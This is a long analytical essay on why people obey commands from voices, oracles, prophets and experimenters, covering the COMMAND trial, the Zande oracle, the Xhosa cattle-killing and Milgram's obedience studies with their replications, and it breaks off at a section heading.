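Birchwood and Chadwick proposed that beliefs about a voice explain behaviour better than the voice itself does. On their account, people who hear a voice act on their beliefs about who is speaking, what the speaker wants, how powerful it is and what will happen if they disobey. A patient who thinks the speaker can kill his family could obey a command that another patient, hearing the same words, ignores. The most important factor is the perceived difference in power, meaning how able the voice seems to carry out its threats compared with how able the hearer feels to withstand them.

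This also explains why the fear can last for years. The patient obeys, the threatened disaster does not happen, and he concludes that obeying prevented it. He never finds out whether refusing would have been safe. Medas and Georgiades argue that appeasement has the same effect, since the woman who took the cold shower could credit the shower with keeping her safe.

An early study of 62 voice hearers supported the account, finding no link between the voice's physical features and how people felt or acted. Later evidence is more mixed. In a study of 30 patients, those with louder and nastier voices did more to protect themselves, including complying with the voice, appeasing it and seeking help, though belief in the voice's power was still the strongest predictor.

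Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, so obeying could still cause the belief. A better test is to weaken the belief without changing the voice and see whether people obey less.

### The COMMAND trial

*Cognitive behaviour therapy to prevent harmful compliance with command hallucinations (COMMAND)* (Birchwood, Michail and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial with 197 patients in Birmingham, Leicester, London and Manchester. All had heard harmful commands for at least six months and had recently acted on them or were appeasing the voice. The researchers randomly assigned 98 patients to a new therapy plus their usual care and 99 to usual care alone.

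The therapy lasted up to nine months, and patients attended 19 sessions on average. Therapists worked on four beliefs: that the voice had absolute power, that the patient must obey or suffer severe punishment, that the voice belonged to someone such as the Devil, and that it had come for a reason, such as punishing an old misdeed. They helped patients check whether the voice could predict the future or carry out its threats, but did not try to silence it. Some religious listeners similarly test a voice before trusting it.

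*The COMMAND trial of cognitive therapy for harmful compliance with command hallucinations* (Birchwood, Mohan and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 25 patients who had finished the therapy. One woman believed her voices would take the therapist's notes, so the therapist suggested putting the notes down to see if they did. The voices didn't take them, and she concluded, "They are just talking." Others found such tests frightening, which is understandable if they thought a powerful enemy was listening. The interviews didn't include people who had dropped out, who may have found the therapy worse.

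Assessors who were not supposed to know which treatment a patient had received measured compliance by interviewing the patient, speaking to a carer or clinician where possible, and searching the medical records. When the accounts conflicted, they recorded the more serious one. Their scale also covered patients who appeased a voice by promising to obey it later, but the main outcome was whether a patient had fully obeyed at least one severe command in the previous nine months.

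At 18 months, 39 of 85 patients in usual care (46%) had complied with harmful commands, compared with 22 of 79 in the therapy group (28%). The odds ratio was 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.88). Odds are the number who complied divided by the number who did not, so the odds with therapy (22 to 57) were a little under half those in usual care (39 to 46). The researchers later described this as roughly halving the rate of harmful compliance, but the rate fell by about two-fifths.

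At nine months, when therapy ended, the rates were 55% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect may have taken time to develop, but the trial can't establish that, because the effect did not differ statistically significantly between the two time points. Across both time points, the odds ratio was 0.57 (0.33 to 0.98).

As the researchers predicted, the voices were no less frequent with the therapy than with usual care, which counts against the idea that patients obeyed less simply because they were less ill. They also predicted that the therapy would make the voices less distressing, but it did not. The control group received no substitute for the extra hours with a therapist. The researchers reply that general support should have improved many symptoms, and only perceived power and compliance changed. This is a fair point, but the therapists talked about those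 two things most, and patients who knew what the therapy was for may have been reluctant to admit to a relapse. The records and outside informants make unreported relapses less likely but don't rule them out.

More than half the patients who received usual care without the therapy did not fully obey a severe command in the second nine months, although most of them had fully obeyed one shortly before joining the trial. Patients probably entered the trial at their worst, so many would have obeyed less later with or without treatment.

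### Did the therapy work by making the voice seem weaker?

In *The COMMAND trial of cognitive therapy to prevent harmful compliance*, Birchwood, Dunn and colleagues (2017) used the trial data to investigate why the therapy worked. Of 30 measures taken before treatment, belief that the voice was all-powerful best predicted full compliance at 18 months. This helps establish the order of events because the belief came before the later obedience, but these patients had also obeyed earlier.

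They then ran a mediation analysis, which divides a treatment's effect into a part that passes through some intermediate change and a part that does not. The intermediate change here was the patient's total score, at nine months, on a questionnaire comparing the voice's power with their own. The results were:

| Part of the effect | Odds ratio for harmful compliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
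| Through perceived power | 0.76 | 0.46 to 0.94 |
| By any other route | 0.53 | 0.22 to 1.50 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.15 to 1.00 |

The interval for the first part lies below 1, which is evidence that the therapy reduced compliance partly by making the voice seem weaker. Odds ratios combine by multiplication (0.76 × 0.53 ≈ 0.40), so their shares are compared on a logarithmic scale. On the best estimates, about 30% of the effect went through perceived power (ln 0.76 ÷ ln 0.40 ≈ 0.3), but the interval for the second part is so wide that the true share could be much larger or smaller. These estimates do not show that perceived power explained the whole effect, as the paper's abstract suggests by calling it "the mediator", and the researchers accept that they cannot rule out other routes.

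The result also depends on the measure of power. The full questionnaire includes strength, confidence, knowledge and the ability to do harm. When the researchers used only the item asking who was more powerful, they could not demonstrate mediation (0.89, interval 0.60 to just over 1). They suggest that a single question may have been too imprecise.

The result is also hard to interpret because the researchers randomized who got the therapy, but not whose view of the voice changed. A patient who was recovering for some other reason might have both seen the voice as less powerful and obeyed it less. The researchers adjusted for differences at the start of the trial, but not for what patients did during the first nine months. Some may have disobeyed first, found that nothing happened, and only then decided that the voice was weak.

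The timing also doesn't quite fit. Between nine and 18 months, the gap between the groups in perceived power shrank from 2.7 points to one point on a scale from 7 to 35, while the gap in compliance grew from 7 to 18 percentage points. A delayed effect would be consistent with those figures, but so would some other benefit of the therapy.

The trial is good evidence that clinicians can reduce obedience to a voice without removing the voice, but weaker evidence that perceived power explains the reduction.

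### People who hear voices but are not patients

Many people who hear voices do not need treatment, but all of these rates come from people who were ill enough to need it. Medas and Georgiades include two studies that compared patients with voice hearers who did not need treatment.

In the first, British researchers compared 22 psychiatric patients with 21 voice hearers who were not patients. The patients thought their voices were more malevolent and powerful, and resisted them more. The non-patients had heard voices for 31 years on average, compared with 13 for the patients, so they were not simply at an earlier stage of illness. In the second, a Dutch study of 40 patients and 135 other voice hearers, people in both groups who were more prone to anxiety and low mood tended to see their voices as more hostile and powerful. Beliefs about voices seem to follow similar patterns in both groups,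 but patients hold more frightening ones.

Neither study measured how often the non-patients obeyed commands. If fear drives obedience, non-patients should obey less often than patients do. But people also obey voices they like, so someone who hears a friendly voice suggesting that she phone her sister might do so nearly every time, and clinicians would not hear about it.

### Do people obey any voice?

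Of 26 voice hearers interviewed, ten obeyed a voice in small matters but refused the same voice when it demanded something life-threatening. This suggests that people don't automatically obey a voice, and that their response depends partly on what it commands. But they can't be counted on to refuse harmful commands, since nearly half of Shawyer's sample had fully carried one out.

People can obey a source that doesn't exist, and severely ill people do so often enough to put themselves and others in danger. But they usually obey a voice after coming to believe that it is powerful, well-intentioned or someone familiar, and patients in the COMMAND trial obeyed less after therapists had challenged such beliefs.

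These percentages should not be applied to AI, because many of the patients were frightened and none of them could turn the voice off as they could a chatbot. The pattern may apply better. People might follow a machine more readily when they think it is powerful or well-meaning, and when they have little to lose by complying. Testing this would take experiments with machines, since studies of hallucinated voices can't confirm it.

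## Oracles, spirits and prophecies in the historical record

Only one person could hear each voice in the clinical studies, but oracles and prophets have directed whole communities, sometimes on whether to fight a war or destroy the food supply. In most of these cases, a person interpreted the source or vouched for it, and many people checked the direction, argued about what it meant or refused to follow it. These cases are therefore weaker support than they first appear for the claim that people need little from a source before they obey it.

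### The Zande poison oracle

The Azande live in central Africa, around the borders of South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard did fieldwork among them in the late 1920s and published a book on their oracles and witchcraft in 1937. According to the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, a catalogue entry for one of his photographs, their highest authority was *benge*, a strychnine-like poison made from the root of a creeper.

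The participants met away from their homes, often at the edge of the fields, to keep the matter secret and to avoid pollution and witchcraft. An operator sat on the ground, held a fowl by the beak and poured in the poison. A questioner nearby asked the poison to kill the bird if one answer was true and to spare it if the other was.

Poison oracles often required a second bird to confirm the verdict. *Divination* (Hong, 2025) quotes Evans-Pritchard's example of a man accused of adultery. The questioner asks the poison to kill a fowl if the man is guilty, and it dies. He then gives poison to another fowl and asks for this one to live if the verdict was true. If the second fowl lives, the man is found guilty. If it dies too, the results contradict each other and there is no valid verdict. Hong points out that this guards against poison that is too strong or too weak, since a batch that kills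 every bird, or none, cannot pass both tests.

The check tests consistency, not accuracy. Suppose every fowl has the same chance *p* of dying, whatever the question. A guilty verdict requires the first fowl to die and the second to survive, and an innocent verdict requires the reverse. Each has probability *p*(1 − *p*). If the poison kills 70% of birds, 21% of consultations will end in a guilty verdict, 21% in an innocent one and the rest in no verdict. So unless the operator controls the dose, any verdict is as random as a fair coin toss. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question twice is also checking consistency, though a chatbot's answer usually has some connection to the facts.

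The Azande knew that the oracle sometimes failed. Evans-Pritchard recorded their explanations: someone had gathered the wrong kind of poison or kept it too long, someone had broken a taboo, or witchcraft had interfered. Because they attributed each failure to a particular batch or session, the oracle kept its general authority. Similarly, someone who gets an absurd reading from a thermometer suspects the battery and still trusts thermometers.

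When the Azande poison oracle, *benge*, killed a fowl, the result needed little interpretation, but people still decided whose oracle had more authority. *Spiders In and Out of Court*, a comparison of divination in different African societies, explains that Azande could refer a decision based on *benge* to a higher court, and ultimately to the king's own oracle. The king's oracle used the same poison and technique, so its extra authority must have come from the king.

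### Athens and the wooden wall

In 480 BC, with a Persian army invading Greece, the Athenians sent envoys to Delphi, where a priestess spoke for the god Apollo. Herodotus reports in his *Histories* (1920 translation) that she told them to abandon their city and flee to the ends of the earth. On the advice of a man from Delphi, they went back as suppliants and asked for a better answer, saying they would otherwise stay in the shrine until they died. The priestess then told them that only a wooden wall would survive, and that "divine Salamis", an island near Athens, would bring death to women's sons.

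The envoys wrote this down and reported it to the Athenians, who disagreed about what it meant. Some older men thought the wooden wall was the acropolis, which had once had a thorn hedge around it. Others thought it was the fleet. Herodotus says the professional readers of oracles took the lines about Salamis to predict a defeat at sea and advised the Athenians to settle in another country. Themistocles, a rising politician, answered that the god would have called the island "cruel", not "divine", if he had meant an Athenian disaster. The Athenians preferred his advice and won at Salamis. A few people who believed the wooden wall was the acropolis barricaded themselves there, and the Persians killed them.

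Athenians used the same few lines of verse to argue for withstanding a siege, fighting at sea and evacuating, so the oracle alone cannot explain what they did. Themistocles had already persuaded them to spend public money on warships, and his reading suited the policy he favoured. But Herodotus mentions nobody who proposed ignoring the oracle. It seems to have limited which arguments people could make, though they could still disagree widely.

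Herodotus wrote decades after the battle of Salamis, when its outcome was well known. The oracle's lines that name Salamis fit it suspiciously well, and someone may have added or revised them afterward.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In April 1856 a girl of about 16 named Nongqawuse began to prophesy near the Gxarha river, in what is now South Africa's Eastern Cape. In the account the Xhosa writer W. W. Gqoba published in 1888, she was guarding the fields against birds when two men appeared and gave the names of people who had died long ago. They told her that the dead would rise if the Xhosa killed all their cattle, which witchcraft had defiled. The Xhosa were also to stop planting, dig new grain pits and build new houses. Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, considers this the only reliable account of the vision, though it was published more than 30 years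 later.

Peires estimates that the Xhosa slaughtered 400,000 cattle and that 40,000 people starved to death. At least 40,000 more left home to look for food. His cattle figure comes from a letter that a colonial official wrote in January 1857, four months before the killing ended. Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) gives 300,000 to 400,000 cattle. The death toll comes from a newspaper and a bishop, but agrees with Peires's own estimate.

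Peires also writes that about 85% of all Xhosa men took part, which is a broader claim than his evidence supports. In an earlier paper, *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1986), he calculated the figure from the fall in the male population of seven chiefdoms during 1857, counting the men who left as believers. These were the most affected chiefdoms in the British-ruled part of the country, so the share among all Xhosa could have been lower.

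Most Xhosa never met Nongqawuse and relied on what others told them. With the help of her uncle Mhlakaza, she took visitors to the river and showed them dark shapes in the water, which she said were the new people waiting to rise. King Sarhili was convinced and ordered his subjects to kill their cattle and destroy their corn. Peires considers his support crucial. At least five other prophets had been active in 1855, some with much the same message, but without the king's support. Still, people did not always follow their rulers. Two chiefs who opposed the killing, Kama and Siwani, lost most of their followers to nephews who supported it.

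When the dead did not rise in mid-August 1856, Sarhili explained that people had sold cattle they should have sacrificed. Nongqawuse and Mhlakaza also blamed the unbelievers, saying the new cattle could not appear until all the old ones were dead. This sustained belief in the prophecy through three more disappointments and gave believers a reason to attack their neighbours' herds. The movement collapsed in May 1857.

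Some people checked for themselves. Mjuza, the son of an earlier prophet, was ready to believe until he visited Nongqawuse and decided that she was a fake. One girl told her father that she could see only thorn bushes on a hillside where he saw signs of the new people, and he threatened to kill her. Other people killed their cattle without believing, so the number who took part is a poor guide to how many believed. A councillor named Gxabagxaba said he was doing it because his chief, Sarhili, had ordered it, not because he trusted the prophets. Gqoba recalled that others gave in because relatives threatened them with spears.

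Historians still disagree about the causes of the Xhosa cattle-killing. The British governor, Sir George Grey, blamed a plot by the chiefs to start a war, while many Xhosa came to believe that Grey had plotted it himself. Bradford and Qotole, in *A great debate*, describe Gqoba already disputing the matter with Charles Brownlee, a former colonial official, in 1888. Peires rejects both explanations. He argues that the movement could not have happened without lungsickness, a cattle disease that reached southern Africa on a Dutch ship in 1853. One chief had lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle to it. Owners were giving up animals that would probably die anyway, and the Xhosa already used sacrifice to put things right after a misfortune.

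His best evidence is where and when people killed their cattle. The disease never reached the herds of Chief Anta, whose chiefdom was the only one to refuse entirely. Chief Feni held out until April 1857, after almost every promised date had passed, and began to slaughter when his own cattle fell ill. But disease alone was not enough to make people kill their cattle, since the Mfengu, African allies of the British, also suffered heavy losses and nearly all refused.

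Slingers (2022), in *Nongqawuse's Prophecies Revisited*, accepts that disease was important but argues that materialist historians have neglected religion. This criticism applies less to Peires than to some others, since much of his 1987 paper is about Xhosa beliefs about ancestors and creation. Historians also disagree about who Mhlakaza was. Peires identified him as Wilhelm Goliat, a Christian convert, which would help explain the Christian ideas in the prophecy. Davies, in *Raising the dead*, argues that this identification was a rumour from 1856 that historians later revived.

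The Xhosa cattle-killing shows that a prophecy can lead a people to disaster, but not that people are easily persuaded to follow one. The Xhosa had lost a series of wars and much of their land, and most of those who obeyed the prophecy had a king, a chief or relatives urging them to do so.

### The crusaders' goose

In 1096, bands of poor people set out for Jerusalem ahead of the main armies of the First Crusade. Albert of Aachen's *History of the Expedition to Jerusalem*, written between 1125 and 1150, claims that some of them thought the Holy Ghost had inspired a goose and a she-goat, and that they made the animals their leaders. If so, they were following creatures that could not have given them directions.

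Guibert of Nogent, a French abbot, had written a more modest version of the story by 1109. In *The Deeds of God Through the Franks*, a goose follows a poor woman who has joined the crusade, and a rumour spreads that the goose is leading her. Guibert adds that it died in Lorraine, and jokes that it would have reached Jerusalem more directly if the woman had eaten it before she left.

Neither man went on the crusade, and both despised the people they were describing. Albert called them "stupid and insanely irresponsible", in the translation quoted by *Ten Unusual Things During the First Crusade* (2015). Walker-Meikle, in *The Goose That Went on Crusade*, argues that Albert wanted to show that people who worshipped animals became like animals and were unfit to be crusaders. That gave him a reason to exaggerate how many people believed in the goose and how devoted they were.

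There probably was a goose, and people probably talked about it, since Guibert was writing within about 13 years of the event. But neither chronicler gives good evidence that anyone changed their plans because of it. The crusaders already intended to go to Jerusalem, so a goose walking the same way would have confirmed their plan without directing it. We don't know whether the woman in Guibert's story encouraged the rumour.

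### Checking the messenger

Anthropologists have often recorded distrust of diviners. Hong describes clients who travel to distant diviners because a local one might have heard the gossip, or who ask questions they already know the answers to. Among the Gisu of Uganda, a sick schoolboy let a diviner suggest one cause after another and rejected them all. He later admitted that he suspected witchcraft and that one of the names the diviner had mentioned was a real possibility, but he had wanted the diviner to tell him without help.

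A client who catches a fraud this way may still believe in divination and look for a better diviner.

The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann did fieldwork at the Vineyard Christian Fellowship, an American evangelical church whose members expect God to answer their prayers directly, without a diviner. Luhrmann explains in *How Do You Hear God's Voice?* that they believe he answers through thoughts, mental images and bodily sensations. Newcomers have to learn which of their thoughts to count as God's. Members only rarely reported a voice that seemed to come from outside themselves.

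A summary of her book from George Fox University lists four tests that members use to judge whether a thought came from God. They ask whether they would have had the thought anyway, whether it is the kind of thing God would say, whether circumstances or other people's prayers confirm it, and whether it brings a feeling of peace. Christianity Today's *Coffee with Jesus* (2012), a review of the book, adds that members often discussed their experiences together. Other people therefore helped vouch for the source, even though each member heard from God alone.

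None of these tests can show where a thought came from. Testing whether a member would have had the thought anyway even favours stray ideas, because a surprising idea is more likely to pass. But a member who rejects whatever contradicts the Bible or causes distress will reject many dangerous commands, wherever they come from. The tests show that people can believe a source speaks to them and still refuse much of what they seem to hear. They do not show how often members followed the thoughts that passed.

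### Why divination lasts

It is puzzling that people kept consulting poisoned fowls to identify adulterers, because the method cannot work. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, argue that people use divination to get accurate information and overestimate how often it works. They interviewed Yi and Wa people in southwest China. When they asked 47 Yi adults how often divination and magic work, the average answer was 64% of the time, and only 9% said never. Among 76 Yi and Wa villagers, 96% thought some diviners were better than others.

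Belief in divination could survive because people hear about fewer failures than successes. A diviner who guesses the sex of unborn babies will be right about half the time. Suppose his neighbours hear about all his successes but only 40% of his failures. For every 100 guesses, they hear of about 50 successes and 20 failures, so he seems to be right about 71% of the time.

People may also infer too much from what others do. A family might pay a diviner they doubt because a cure would be worth far more than the fee, and their neighbours might take the visit as a sign of confidence. Hong and Henrich simulated these influences on a computer, along with people's initial expectations. In one set of runs, the method worked 10% of the time, but simulated people who started with a strong belief in it came to think it worked 34% of the time.

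People act as though accuracy matters, which supports this theory. After a diviner chooses an animal for sacrifice by reading bubbles around an egg yolk, some Yi clients ask another diviner to confirm the choice from cracks in a sheep's shoulder blade. But the simulation shows only that these errors could keep a useless practice going. Hong and Henrich did not measure how many failures the villagers left unreported. Their survey question also combined divination with magic, so some respondents may have been thinking of patients who recovered after a ritual.

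Another theory is that divination is useful because it is random. In 1957 the anthropologist Omar Khayyam Moore discussed the Naskapi of Labrador, who heated a caribou's shoulder blade and used the marks to decide where to hunt. Hunters who kept returning to the site of their last success might teach the caribou to avoid it, whereas a random choice gives the animals no pattern to learn. In a related argument, Henrich suggests in Nautilus' *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith* that people may be better off not knowing that the bones can't predict anything, because they might otherwise go back to their own intuitions and do worse. The Zande double test would also be a good randomiser, because it gives even odds however strong the poison is.

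The logic is sound for hunting and perhaps for war, where the other side can learn. It does not explain why people use divination to find the cause of an illness, its most common use among the Yi and Wa. The Yi also repeat their two-step procedure until they get a favourable sign, which removes much of the randomness. Moore had no figures showing that hunters who followed the bones caught more caribou.

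Divination may also last because it spreads responsibility. Hong describes the sociologist George Park's argument about families choosing where to build a house. Moving away from relatives could cause a quarrel, but a diviner's verdict "depersonalizes" the choice and gives the family an excuse. Some evidence suggests that divination affects who gets blamed. When a raid fails, the Turkana of East Africa blame the leader if he ignored a divination, so a cautious leader has good reason to follow one. In China in 7 BC, someone invented a sighting of Mars near the star Antares, a terrible omen for a ruler, and the emperor forced his chancellor to take responsibility by killing himself.

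However, people who used divination only to justify their decisions to others would stop once they had the answer they needed. Greek generals often repeated their sacrifices before a battle, which makes more sense if they wanted to know what the gods thought. Many people also consult diviners privately, when they have nobody to persuade.

Hong and Henrich add that shifting blame works only if people believe in the method. This is a good reply, but the person who consults the oracle need not believe in it. Likewise, a manager who doesn't trust a piece of software could still blame it for a firing, as long as the staff trusted it.

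## Laboratory obedience to a human authority

A king backed the Xhosa prophecy and the courts backed the Zande oracle, so we can't tell how many people would have followed either without that backing. The psychologist Stanley Milgram could separate an order from its backing because he wrote the orders himself and chose who would give them. Humans gave all the orders in his experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, so the results are only indirect evidence about machines, but they do show which features of a source make people more likely to obey it.

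### The procedure and the first result

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, describes the first version. He recruited 40 men from the area around New Haven, Connecticut, for what they thought was a study of memory. He paid them $4.50 each and said they could keep it whatever happened. A session went as follows:

1. The participant met an experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a likeable middle-aged man who seemed to be another volunteer. Both were playing parts.
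2. The two volunteers drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the participant always got that role.
3. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.
4. The participant sat at a machine with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts. The labels began at "Slight Shock" and went up to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches said only "XXX". He received a real 45-volt shock as a sample, but the learner never received any.
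5. The participant tested the learner's memory of a list of word pairs. After each wrong answer he had to give a shock, moving up one switch each time.
6. The learner gave about three wrong answers for every right one. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that there was silence, which the experimenter said to treat as a wrong answer.
7. If the participant objected, the experimenter used up to four prods, in order: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue" and "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the participant still refused, the session ended.

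Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) went to the last switch. Five stopped after giving 300 volts, and nine stopped between 315 and 375 volts. Milgram described the set-up to 14 Yale psychology students, who predicted on average that about 1% of people would go to the end. Few of the men obeyed calmly. Many sweated, trembled or stuttered, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter or smiling.

The 65% is the share of men who obeyed to the end, but the share of shocks they gave when told to was much higher, at about 99%. Together, the men gave 1,080 shocks and refused 14. Even those who eventually defied the experimenter had already obeyed him at least 20 times.

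### Changing who gives the order

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. In most of the later ones, the learner complained aloud and, at 150 volts, demanded to be let out. These protests made little difference to obedience. In the new baseline version described in *Obedience to Authority* (Milgram, 1974), the learner also said his heart was bothering him, and again 26 of 40 people continued to the end.

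The table shows the versions of Milgram's experiment that are most informative about the source of the command. It combines figures from his book with counts that Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) took from his archive for *Meta-Milgram*. The archive includes versions he left out of the book.

| Who gave the orders, or what else changed | Went to the last switch |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room (new baseline) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
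| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Experimenter leaves, and an apparent volunteer suggests raising the shocks | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Experimenter puts an apparent volunteer in charge, then leaves | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Two experimenters disagree at 150 volts | 0 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
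| Run-down office with no visible link to Yale | 19 of 40 (48%) |
| Nobody gives orders, and participants choose the shocks | 1 of 40 (3%) |

The last row shows that almost nobody gave the strongest shock without being told to. This result is the most relevant to whether commands affect behavior, which the studies of hallucinated voices could not settle.

Obedience fell sharply when the experimenter left the room. Milgram found that several people who took orders by telephone secretly gave weaker shocks than the experimenter had asked for, and some assured him that they were raising the level. They found it easier to lie than to refuse. Recorded instructions were the nearest Milgram came to an experimenter who wasn't a person. Somewhat more people obeyed the recordings than obeyed a live voice on the telephone, but the difference was six people and could easily be chance.

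The two versions in which an apparent volunteer gave the orders are harder to interpret. In the published version, an actor posing as a volunteer claimed to have just thought of raising the shock after every mistake. Sixteen of 20 people refused to follow him. When he then tried to give the shocks himself, five of them physically intervened, and one threw him into a corner of the room. Milgram concluded that orders have no force when they do not come from an authority. But in an unpublished version, the experimenter gave another apparent volunteer the authority to choose the shock levels, and 11 of 20 people went to the end. Haslam and colleagues take this as evidence that people will obey a peer if the directions are explicit. The experimenter may also have lent the volunteer his own authority, much as King Sarhili did for Nongqawuse. The groups are too small to show which explanation is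 right, but in either case many people obeyed a volunteer with no rank of his own after the experimenter had appointed him.

When one experimenter said to stop and the other said to go on, 18 of 20 people stopped at once, one had already stopped, and one gave a single further shock. The archive records a second part of this version, in which four of the 20 went to the end. Seeing fellow teachers refuse also made people much less obedient. But Milgram (1965), in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, found that fellow teachers who obeyed did not make people more obedient.

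The institution's reputation seems to have mattered less than Milgram expected. In the run-down office, an unknown private firm claimed to be doing research for industry. Some participants were suspicious, and one wrote afterwards that he should have checked up on the firm, but the fall in obedience was not statistically significant.

In the 21 versions of Milgram's experiment where obeying meant going to the last switch, 323 of 740 people (44%) obeyed. The common claim that two-thirds of people obey is therefore true only of some versions. Haslam and colleagues also found that the learner's situation affected obedience about as much as the experimenter's did. Twelve of 40 people went to the end when they had to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate, and 3 of 20 did when the learner was a friend or relative.

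These figures probably also reflect more pressure than the published procedure allowed. Haslam and colleagues note that, on the tapes, the experimenter often went beyond his four prods.

### Partial replications

Ethics committees would not now allow the full experiment, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, ended each session just after 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. In his main version, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to continue after that demand, compared with 33 of 40 (83%) in Milgram's new baseline condition. Another 30 people first watched somebody else refuse, and 19 of them (63%) were still ready to continue.

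Burger chose 150 volts because most of Milgram's participants who passed that point went on to 450 volts. Of the 33 who passed it in Milgram's new baseline condition, 26 (79%) did so. At the same rate, about 55% of participants in Burger's main version would have reached 450 volts (0.70 × 0.79 ≈ 0.55).

*Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in Poland with 80 people that stopped after the tenth switch, at 150 volts. Seventy-two (90%) pressed all ten switches. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram’s Experiment Today?* describes this as more obedience than Milgram found, but points out that the shocks were weaker.

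Stopping early removes the hardest part of the test. In Milgram's first version, all 40 men pressed the first ten switches, and 14 of them refused later. The Polish figure is also easier to reach than Burger's, because the learner first demands to be let out only after the tenth shock. A participant who presses the tenth switch has ignored cries of pain but not a request for release. Burger did include the request, which may be why his figure is lower, but his 55% depends on people today behaving after 150 volts as people did in the early 1960s, which nobody has tested. Elms (2009), who had been Milgram's research assistant, questioned how far Burger had replicated the original.

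The replications are good evidence that most people will still begin to hurt a stranger when an experimenter tells them to, but much weaker evidence about how many would continue to the end.

### Milgram's explanation

Milgram thought that people who enter a hierarchy can shift into what he called the agentic state. In this state, they see themselves as instruments for carrying out another person's wishes, so they no longer feel responsible for what they do. They still care about behaving well, but to them this now means doing the job properly.

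Some participants fit this description closely. At 375 volts one man, worried because the learner had stopped answering, asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility. The experimenter said yes, and the man hurried through the rest of the list to 450 volts. Pasqual Gino, a water inspector, thought he had killed the learner. When his wife later raised the possibility that the man had died, he answered, "So he's dead. I did my job!" In another version, participants only read out the words while somebody else pressed the switches, and 37 of 40 continued to the end.

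But Gino's second reason was that Yale knew more than he did. He was deferring to an expert's judgment, which the experimenter encouraged by telling people that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage. Some participants may have continued because they believed this claim rather than because they felt like instruments.

The evidence on responsibility is mixed. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) defend the agentic state in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, but they acknowledge that when Milgram asked participants to divide up the responsibility for the learner's suffering, those who had obeyed fully gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. They reply that people may blame themselves afterwards for something they did not feel responsible for at the time. That is possible, but the same objection applies to participants' later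 remarks that they were only following orders, which are much of the evidence for the theory.

The effect of the learner's distance is also hard to explain if obedient people have stopped acting on their own conscience. Milgram answered that this shift is often incomplete. The learner's cries cause what he called strain, and people disobey when the strain becomes stronger than the pressures that keep them obeying. This fits the results but makes the theory hard to test, because some balance of strain and those pressures could account for any level of obedience.

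Grzyb and Dolinski tried to change how responsible participants felt. Forty participants only tested the learner, as in Milgram's procedure, and another 40 first spent about eight minutes teaching him the material. All ten switches were pressed by 36 of those who only tested him and 31 of those who also taught him. The difference was not statistically significant, and their Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about seven to one, although Grzyb and Dolinski treat it as real. Those who had taught the learner needed significantly more prods, so they may have been more reluctant even if nearly as many obeyed.

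### Helping a cause

The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of the archive study) and Stephen Reicher think Milgram's participants were willing helpers. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), they argue that people do terrible things when they identify with an authority who presents them as virtuous. On this account, called engaged followership, participants gave shocks because they believed in science and wanted the study to succeed, and stopped when they came to identify more with the learner.

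In a 2012 study, Reicher, Haslam and a colleague asked psychologists and students to read descriptions of 15 versions of Milgram's experiment and estimate how far participants would identify with each side. Milgram's participants had obeyed more in the versions where the raters expected them to identify with the experimenter and science. *Shock Treatment*, which restaged the experiments, adds historical evidence that Adolf Eichmann and other Nazi officials believed in their work and showed initiative in it. This counts against the view that they were mindless bureaucrats, but it is a poor guide to how people behave in a laboratory they have just entered, because the officials had served their movement for years.

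The best-known argument for engaged followership is that people who were simply obeying orders would have complied most with the clearest order, and Milgram's participants reportedly did not. Of his four prods, only the fourth, "You have no other choice, you must go on," is plainly an order, and critics of Milgram report that everyone who heard it refused. One participant, a medical technician named Gretchen Brandt, replied that she thought they were there of their own free will, and stopped. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* describes a 2011 study by Burger and colleagues that also found people were less likely to comply as the prods became more forceful.

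The order of the prods weakens this argument. The experimenter used the fourth prod only on people who had just resisted the other three, and they might have refused whatever he said next. In 2014, Haslam, Reicher and a colleague tried to avoid this problem with an online task in which different people received different prods. They found that appeals to science worked better than orders. But, as Grzyb and Dolinski point out, nobody in that task was hurting anyone or facing an experimenter in person.

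Grzyb and Dolinski also argue that a polite request from an authority can amount to a command. This is convincing, since employees usually understand "could you stay late tonight?" as an instruction. Grzyb and Dolinski add that the fourth prod made people rebel because it broke a promise that they could leave at any time. This explanation fits recent replications, in which researchers make that promise repeatedly. It fits Milgram's first experiment less well, since his 1963 paper mentions only a promise that participants could keep the money.

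They make three further criticisms of engaged followership. The first is that willing helpers should not have needed so much prodding or suffered so much stress. The second is that the experts who gave the 2012 ratings expected participants in the new baseline to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet that version produced some of the highest obedience. This criticism is not decisive, because one exception doesn't refute a pattern across 15 versions and the ratings came from outsiders. The third and most damaging is that when Grzyb and colleagues presented the memory task to some participants as a commercial marketing test, those people obeyed as often as people who thought they were helping science. Supporters could reply that people also like to help a business that has hired them, but "identifying with a cause" would then mean little more than being cooperative.

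### Two people to avoid hurting

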